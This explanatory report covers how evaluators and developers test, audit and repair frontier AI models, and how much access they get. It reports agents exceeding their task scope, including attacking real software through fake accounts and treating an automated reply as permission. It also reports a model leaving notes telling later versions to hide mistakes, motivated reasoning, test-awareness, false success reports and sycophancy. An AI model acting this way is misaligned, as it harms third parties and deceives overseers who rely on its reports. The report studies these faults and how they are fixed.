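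CAISI's tests of American models are voluntary too. Cybersecurity Dive calls CAISI's 2026 testing arrangement a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had earlier scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. It was unclear which testing standards CAISI would apply.

It conducted several of its published evaluations jointly with AISI. In late 2024, when both institutes still had "Safety" in their names, they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that could be tested without negotiating with its developer, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

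A June 2026 executive order gave the US government a larger role in testing before release. It set up a voluntary preview in which the government sees certain models before any other outside partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. RUSI's analysis criticises the secrecy of the criteria and notes that there is no public account of what the access involves. This makes it hard to judge how thorough the American review is, or how much of it CAISI does.

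A private evaluator can sometimes get access to models that no government has asked to see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies let outsiders test their best internal models. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, as with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An institute that tests models only shortly before release would miss this internal use. To turn METR's 44 incidents into a rate, an evaluator would need to know how many runs went as intended.

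### Losing access and getting it back

A voluntary arrangement can end without anyone breaking a rule. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from other users. The US government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, but it had shown that it could quickly cut off foreigners' access to a model.

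Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model while granting access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete confirmed part of this in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had access. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra before its release.

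Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources and said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official defended the request, saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT‑6 Astra weeks before, unless American testers had already finished testing it. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

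On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. By saying "retain", he avoided saying that Britain had lost any access.

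Narayan's example doesn't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had started sharing again, because the reported request concerned those two companies and Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model. The Zero Energy results are better evidence for OpenAI, because AISI had a pre-release version of GPT‑6.2 Astra. The evidence for Anthropic is less clear. Narayan did not list every model AISI was testing, as The Indian Express noted.

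When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI had the same staff and budget in September as in August, but it could not test Mythos 5.1.

### How often, and why

An evaluator with access can quantify a fault, which is very hard to do from a user's complaint. These counts come from AISI's July evaluation, except for the number of affected Mythos 5 runs, which comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

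| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These numbers are rough. Even if the runs were independent, nine in 43 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them. The five models at the bottom averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves one time in ten would get through nine runs without incident about 39% of the time ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$), so their clean record is only weak evidence that they are safer.

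AISI followed up with a larger test in a simulation, where agents could attack software outside the scope of their task without hurting anyone. It ran OpenAI's models with their cyber classifiers off. GPT‑6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT‑5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT‑5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT‑6 Astra still completed attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

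Figures like these are useful to a developer because they show that the newer model is worse and that clearer instructions don't completely solve the problem. OpenAI can also use them as a baseline for comparison with a repaired model. But AISI warns that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. Such signs are hard to remove. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name despite the institute's countermeasures. The simulation also drew on incidents that had already happened, and AISI calls finding entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem.

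AISI has tried to explain this behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had supposedly done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would cause harm. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

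A possible reason appeared in the chain of thought, where Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. If the model were simply confused, it should sometimes make the opposite mistake and take a simulated person for a real one, but AISI never saw it do that, according to The Indian Express. The institute calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whichever conclusion let it continue the task. It found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

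Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack in 83% of its runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% is consistent with the 21% in the table because the replays began well into the task, whereas the original runs began at the start and many never reached a similar point.

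AISI and Anthropic agree that the fault is real, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from newer models being more aware that they are being tested. Repeating the same test won't settle this, because a well-trained model and one that has recognized the test can produce the same clean transcript. Separating the two explanations would mean retraining a newer model without the relevant change, which requires training access.

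## Tracing the fault to its cause

AISI counted how often Mythos 5 attacked strangers and read the reasoning that came before the attacks. It couldn't tell which part of the training had produced that reasoning, because the evidence is in the developer's training data, reward models and checkpoints, which outsiders have rarely seen for a frontier model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a few outsiders access.

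### One false report, four possible causes

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that every test has passed when several have failed.

The cause may be the training data. If the example answers the model learned to imitate include unchecked reports of success, the model will write reports like them. The developer then has to remove or rewrite those examples and train the model again.

A faulty reward can teach the same habit. If a reward model scores a confident report above an honest admission of failure, cleaning up the examples achieves little, because reinforcement learning will bring the habit back. The developer has to correct the reward model or give it less weight.

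The fault may instead lie in a badly built training environment, even if the reward works well. The scoring rule might check the agent's closing message without running the tests, or the exercise might be impossible, as many in ExploitGym were, so that only a false report can score. The developer then has to repair the exercises or throw them out.

There may also be nothing wrong with the model. If the live service cuts off long test results and the failures come at the end, the agent never receives them. Honesty training would not help, but an engineer could fix the problem in an afternoon.

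Someone inside the company can separate these causes. The easiest check is to run the same weights outside the live service. If the false reports stop, the fault lies in deployment. If they continue, the investigator can test old checkpoints. If the fault appeared at one point and then stayed, the investigator can find where it began by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding half of the range and repeating, which takes only six tests for 64 checkpoints.

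Each of those tests can take many runs, though. If a fault occurs in 3% of runs, the investigator needs 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once ($1-0.97^{99}\approx 0.95$), so testing six checkpoints takes about 600 runs. The investigator then knows roughly when the fault arose and can check the data, environments and rewards in use at the time. To confirm a suspected cause, the developer has to retrain from the earlier checkpoint with only that one thing changed.

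Apollo Research calls an inquiry into this material a training-run assessment. It would cover checkpoints, records of training runs, environments, reward signals, example data and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions. It plans to conduct such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. A scheming model has a reason to behave well in a test, and the records of its training may contain traces of scheming from before it learned to do so. OpenAI found one kind of trace during the training of GPT‑5.6 Sol, when the model left instructions telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users.

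### The auditing game

To test how much inside access helps, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues planted a fault in a model and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The researchers began by inventing 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that described these quirks as established facts. Further training then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the quirks, so it added chocolate even to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to admit this when asked.

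The researchers had held back the other five quirks to find out what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to act on those five. It acted on them too, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. They knew nothing about the objective or how the researchers had planted it. Three teams received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts through an API, and it did not find the objective.

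The successful teams used several methods. Some were behavioural, such as prompts designed to make the model give itself away. Others involved searching the training data, where the documents about reward models were waiting for anyone who looked for the right words. Teams also used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. If $x$ is the list of numbers passing through one layer of the model, the tool approximates it as

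$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity called a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero at any moment, so a researcher can examine the few active features and work out what each responds to. An auditor who sees an odd answer can find the features active during it, then look up which training documents activate the same ones. In this model, searching this way from a strange recipe turned up a document about what reward models score highly.

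The API team had no such route. Someone in its position might notice the chocolate and several other oddities, but these would seem unrelated, and the model had learned not to explain them.

Only one team had API access, which is a very small sample, and that team may have been weaker or less lucky than the others. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. Searching the training data was also more useful in this experiment than it would usually be, because training data rarely contains documents that describe a real fault.

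After the game, the researchers tried eight auditing techniques when they already knew the answer. One technique, having the model write the user's side of the conversation, didn't require access to the weights. The model had learned not to reveal the answer when writing as the assistant, but it revealed more when writing as the user. Outsiders could use this technique on a closed model if its API allowed them to, but many chat services don't.

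### Automated auditors

Anthropic researchers later gave the same game to an AI agent. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that the agent found the root cause in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. Human teams with inside access did better, but agents cost far less, and a developer can start hundreds at once.

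One planted objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built a larger one, *AuditBench* (2026). It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The researchers gave an investigator agent different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour.

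Interpretability tools sometimes helped the *AuditBench* agent, but it did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. Its better results with black-box tools are evidence against treating the 2025 game as proof that auditors need the weights. But the agent only had to name the behaviour, whereas the human teams in the game also had to explain where it came from. Prompting can reveal that a model is loyal to some country without revealing whether the loyalty came from a poisoned data set or a carelessly designed reward.

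*AuditBench* also confirms the worry about planted documents. Models that learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour itself. Additional training not to confess made models even harder to audit. Real faults probably resemble the harder cases, since a developer who accidentally rewards flattery produces many examples of it but no document explaining it.

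### When the reward reads the scratchpad

Some faults leave almost no evidence for outsiders to find. A model in training may write in its chain of thought, or scratchpad, that it will fake a test result. If the scoring system can read this and penalizes it, the model earns the same reward whether it stops faking results or only stops writing about it. Developers therefore try to keep the scoring system from reading the chain of thought, so that it stays useful as evidence.

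This separation failed at Anthropic. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing this smaller error.

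The 8% measures exposure, not how much the models' reasoning changed. That change depends on how the reward function used the text it had access to, and measuring it properly would require a comparison with a model trained without the error.

Nobody could have found this by talking to Claude. Reading its chain of thought wouldn't have helped much either, because clean reasoning looks the same as reasoning that was trained to look clean. AISI relied on chains of thought to diagnose motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. An evaluator who works that way needs to know whether the developer's reward function ever had access to the chains of thought, and only someone with the training code or its records can check.

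OpenAI has made a similar mistake. In some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) read the chain of thought. OpenAI examined the consequences and presented evidence that the chain of thought remained useful for monitoring. An outside reviewer discussed the matter with OpenAI staff and mostly agreed, in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. This second opinion is useful, but it came after OpenAI had found the error and written up its own analysis.

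### Looking inside a frontier model

Interpretability tools might reveal some of what a model leaves out of its scratchpad, and many of them are public. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides ready-made sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 family of open-weight models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Anthropic has released software for tracing which features lead to which others in open-weight models. Goodfire, an American interpretability company, has published sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights, so a model's size alone doesn't stop outsiders from studying it this way.

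Closed weights keep outside researchers from using sparse autoencoders to trace a fault inside a frontier model. A sparse autoencoder works only on the model it was trained on, so one made for Gemma is no use on Claude. To make one for Claude, a researcher would have to run Claude on a great deal of text and record its internal activity, which only Anthropic can arrange. Although the methods are largely public, the developers of closed frontier models keep the autoencoders that work on them.

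*Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. It looked for features associated with reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. The pipeline flagged transcripts in which such a feature was more active than in 99% of cases, grouped them, and filtered out the harmless ones. This gives staff a sensible place to start reading, but it can't measure how common deception is, because a 99th-percentile cutoff will always flag something, however well the model behaves.

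Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports a finding from the same family of tools. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test, although it had written nothing of the kind in its scratchpad. An outside evaluator running those tests would have seen good behaviour and no sign of suspicion. The figure depends on whether Anthropic's researchers correctly identified what the features represent, which outsiders can't check without the model. A developer also can't tell from the figure which data or environments taught the model to recognise tests.

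### From pledge to contract

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment, as Charnock and colleagues note. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, because a company can have its controls assessed without giving the assessor employee-like access.

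The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The companies signed agreements.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | Access | Publication |
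|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
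| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would cover monitoring | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | After redaction of confidential details |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | After redaction of confidential details |
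| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults that interpretability can find during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These conversations may be as useful as the equipment and access, because someone who worked on a training run can point to the training environment that everyone had doubts about.

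METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can dispute the redaction in public, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the model's architecture are exceptions, but the reports differ on how. Reuters describes them as off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them as things Anthropic can remove from a report. An evaluator who can't see the architecture would struggle to build interpretability tools for the model and would have to rely on Anthropic's.

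METR is so far the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest, which allows narrow reviews and requires Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic plans a middle level that would give evaluators more information and let them publish without permission. It is also working with Faculty (Accenture's AI business) and is in talks with Hugging Face.

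Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, and he expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a good objection to any claim that METR has checked the whole company, but it is weaker when the six are tracing one known fault, since three people reconstructed most of the Hugging Face attack.

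METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. It had reviewed parts of earlier Anthropic reports before it had staff inside the company, so the new reviews don't by themselves show what embedded access adds. METR does have money for the work, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

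OpenAI followed on November 16 with a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's is the most detailed of its four agreements. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, although the start date was not public when the company announced the project. They will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

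1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would be detectable.

The first claim is about causes, and Apollo can investigate it only because OpenAI will supply training data, checkpoints and records of how it intervened in training. An evaluator with access to a good API could make progress on the second. The fourth depends on chains of thought remaining honest, so OpenAI's accidental grading of them is directly relevant.

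OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It can also redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its findings, which METR and Redwood could not fully do after their summer test of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

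METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it will examine. But the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code.

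Goodfire's role is different, because its main readers are the OpenAI researchers who will use its findings to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Contract work may be exactly what OpenAI needs to correct a model, since the people who find the cause will be talking to those who can remove it, but it counts for much less as independent scrutiny.

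### Is this employee-like access?

Several AI safety researchers answered no within days. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee worried about a training run may well keep quiet.

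Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, and the three said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He knows how OpenAI handled outside investigators, but he is in dispute with the company.

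Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the pledge. Employees don't normally need approval for each colleague they talk to. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz observes. The lack of an agreed standard is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work and refusing requests only for a specific reason. They also recommend that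 assessments continue indefinitely, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo's four months and two reports fall well short of that.

But OpenAI's terms are better for tracing a fault than the argument over Slack suggests. They list the checkpoints, training data and transcripts that an investigator would ask for, and they direct METR to a particular training run. Most of Anthropic's published terms concern whom METR can talk to and what it can publish. Neither company has announced that an assessor can repeat part of a training run with one thing changed, so an outsider who suspects a cause may still have to ask the developer to test it.

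The assessors the two companies have named are all private organisations. AISI would need a comparable agreement and, for American models, probably the US government's consent. It could practise on open-weight models, but their developers rarely publish the training data and reward models, so the institute could look for a fault in such a model and still be unable to identify its cause.

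## Changing the model from inside the company

Unlike an outside institute, the developer of a closed model can change almost anything about it and start fixing a problem before anyone has found the cause. It can fix some problems in hours, but others require training the model again or not releasing it.

| Repair | What the developer needs | Time or cost | What it can repair | How it goes wrong |
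|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Control of the service | One night for GPT‑4o | Habits the model can suppress when told to | The model follows the instruction unevenly, and the habit stays in the weights |
| Add or tune a filter | Control of the service, and a classifier that recognises the fault | – | Dangerous requests and answers | It blocks harmless users and misses new wordings |
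| Return to an earlier version | A saved version without the fault, and chips to run it | About 24 hours for GPT‑4o | Faults that arrived with an update | The update's improvements disappear too |
| Fine-tune on corrective examples | The weights, good examples and some compute | About 120 examples in one GPT‑4o experiment | Faults that examples can train away | The fault survives in situations unlike the examples |
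| Change the reward or environments and retrain | The training recipe and a lot of compute | – | Faults that the training keeps rewarding | The new reward has side effects of its own |
| Withhold the model | Authority to cancel a launch | Lost sales until a successor is ready | Nothing in the model, but customers never meet the fault | Staff may go on using the model internally |

### Prompts, filters and old versions

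An engineer can write "don't flatter the user" into a system prompt without knowing why the model flatters. But the instruction may not fully override what the model learned in training. It also applies only where the developer includes it, so a business that uses the same model through the API with its own prompt may still get the flattery.

Filters work best on faults that show up in a single message, such as instructions for breaking into a network. They work poorly against flattery, because blocking a fawning answer leaves the user with no answer. They also block legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when safety filters stopped its staff from analysing the attack on their company. OpenAI has tried to make its safeguards more selective. According to the system card for GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model so that the company can make it refuse more for users it flags as potentially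 high risk. OpenAI can then be stricter with those users without retraining the model or changing it for everyone else.

Going back to an earlier version is the most dependable quick repair because the developer already knows how that version behaves. It works only if the earlier version lacked the fault and the developer can still run it.

### GPT‑4o, day by day

OpenAI used two of these repairs on GPT‑4o in April 2025. Its usual checks on the update had included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

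OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, but the company had no pre-launch evaluation for it, and its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned users who intended harm. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few experts' impressions. It relied on the metrics, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

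The A/B test was a particularly weak check for flattery because it measured user approval, which the new training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well on it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they started to restore the earlier version. This took around 24 hours because they were trying to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

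In its first explanation, on April 29, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second, on May 2, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

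Users had been back on the old version for days while OpenAI was still investigating what had happened. OpenAI was right to restore the service first, because waiting for the investigation would have left people with the flattering model.

In the second account, OpenAI also promised changes to its launch process. It would test for sycophancy before each launch and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for stopping one, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try models early, and it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. These measures might catch a flattering model before launch, but they wouldn't stop the training from producing one. To change the training, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.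 This addresses the reward itself, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because users may take months to regret a decision the model encouraged, such as a business plan.

### How one more signal can tip the balance

OpenAI's accounts don't give the weight of each reward signal, so the numbers in this example are invented. A developer scores answers for quality and for how well they use what the model remembers about the user. The developer then adds a third signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

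| Signal | Weighting | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Use of memory | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Thumbs | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With only the quality and memory signals, the candid answer scores 0.98 and the flattering answer scores 0.94. Adding the thumbs ratings raises the scores to 1.08 and 1.10, so reinforcement learning starts to favour the flattering answer. With the thumbs ratings but no memory signal, the candid answer would still have won by 0.90 to 0.86, so a team that tested each signal separately would have approved both.

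An engineer who knows the weightings can work out how far to go back. The candid answer leads by 0.04 before the thumbs count, and the thumbs favour the flattering one by 0.30. If $w$ is the weighting of the thumbs, flattery wins when

$$0.30\,w>0.04,\quad\text{that is, when } w>0.13$$

Halving the weighting to 0.1 would therefore give the candid answer the higher score again, 1.03 to 1.02. It would also keep a signal that OpenAI considers useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone who knew which signals the developer used, but not their weightings, could only remove a signal entirely or guess at a weighting.

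In this example, removing the memory signal would stop the flattery just as well as removing the thumbs signal, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the developer has found the only cause. The calculation also covers only one pair of answers, while real training involves an enormous number of pairs with different margins. With a margin as narrow as 1.03 to 1.02 here, the flattering answer would still score higher on plenty of other prompts. The developer would have to retrain with the new weighting and measure the result.

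### Goblins

Removing a faulty reward signal may not be enough if later models have already learned from its results. Starting with GPT‑5.1, OpenAI's models often mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. A signal meant to reward good answers in that style had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

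The rest came from other personalities. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's answers as training data. Retiring the personality in March 2026 was therefore only part of the fix, and OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained the creature words.

GPT‑5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the new model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt. A developer that starts training one model while still investigating a fault in the last may have to patch that fault in the new model, even after learning how to remove it. The goblins were easy to find because an engineer can search the training data for the word. A habit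 of overstating what an agent has done could spread in the same way, but engineers couldn't find it by searching for particular words.

### A repair with 120 examples

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT‑4o on answers containing insecure code made it malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on other bad advice has the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model that, after training on wrong answers about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

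In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after the bad training. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", had become much more active. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT‑4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models made them behave better. The researchers' explanation is that GPT‑4o had already learned to imitate such characters from its pre-training data, and that training it on bad code, which those characters would write, brings out the rest of their behaviour too.

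The researchers then tried to undo the damage by taking a model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and training it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, the malicious answers had almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with insecure code. But the health advice mainly reduced the malicious answers, and the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

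This fault was easy to repair because the researchers had caused it themselves with brief training and already had 44 questions that reliably brought it out. Wang and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean light fine-tuning will fix every kind of misbehaviour.

The retraining may not have completely removed the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard test questions. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure coding tasks, the models gave malicious answers again.

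The same pattern appeared when models were trained on a mix of good and bad examples from the start. GPT‑4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for that coding format. Another model, trained on recipes that included some for poisonous fish dishes, behaved well unless the prompt mentioned the sea. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip.

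The corrective examples were still worth using, because they made misbehaviour rarer even when the cues were present. Dubiński and colleagues repaired their models with general conversation, and secure code might have worked better, since it reversed more of the original damage in the earlier study. But a developer that tried to repair GPT‑4o with 10,000 chats and then reran its usual test would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

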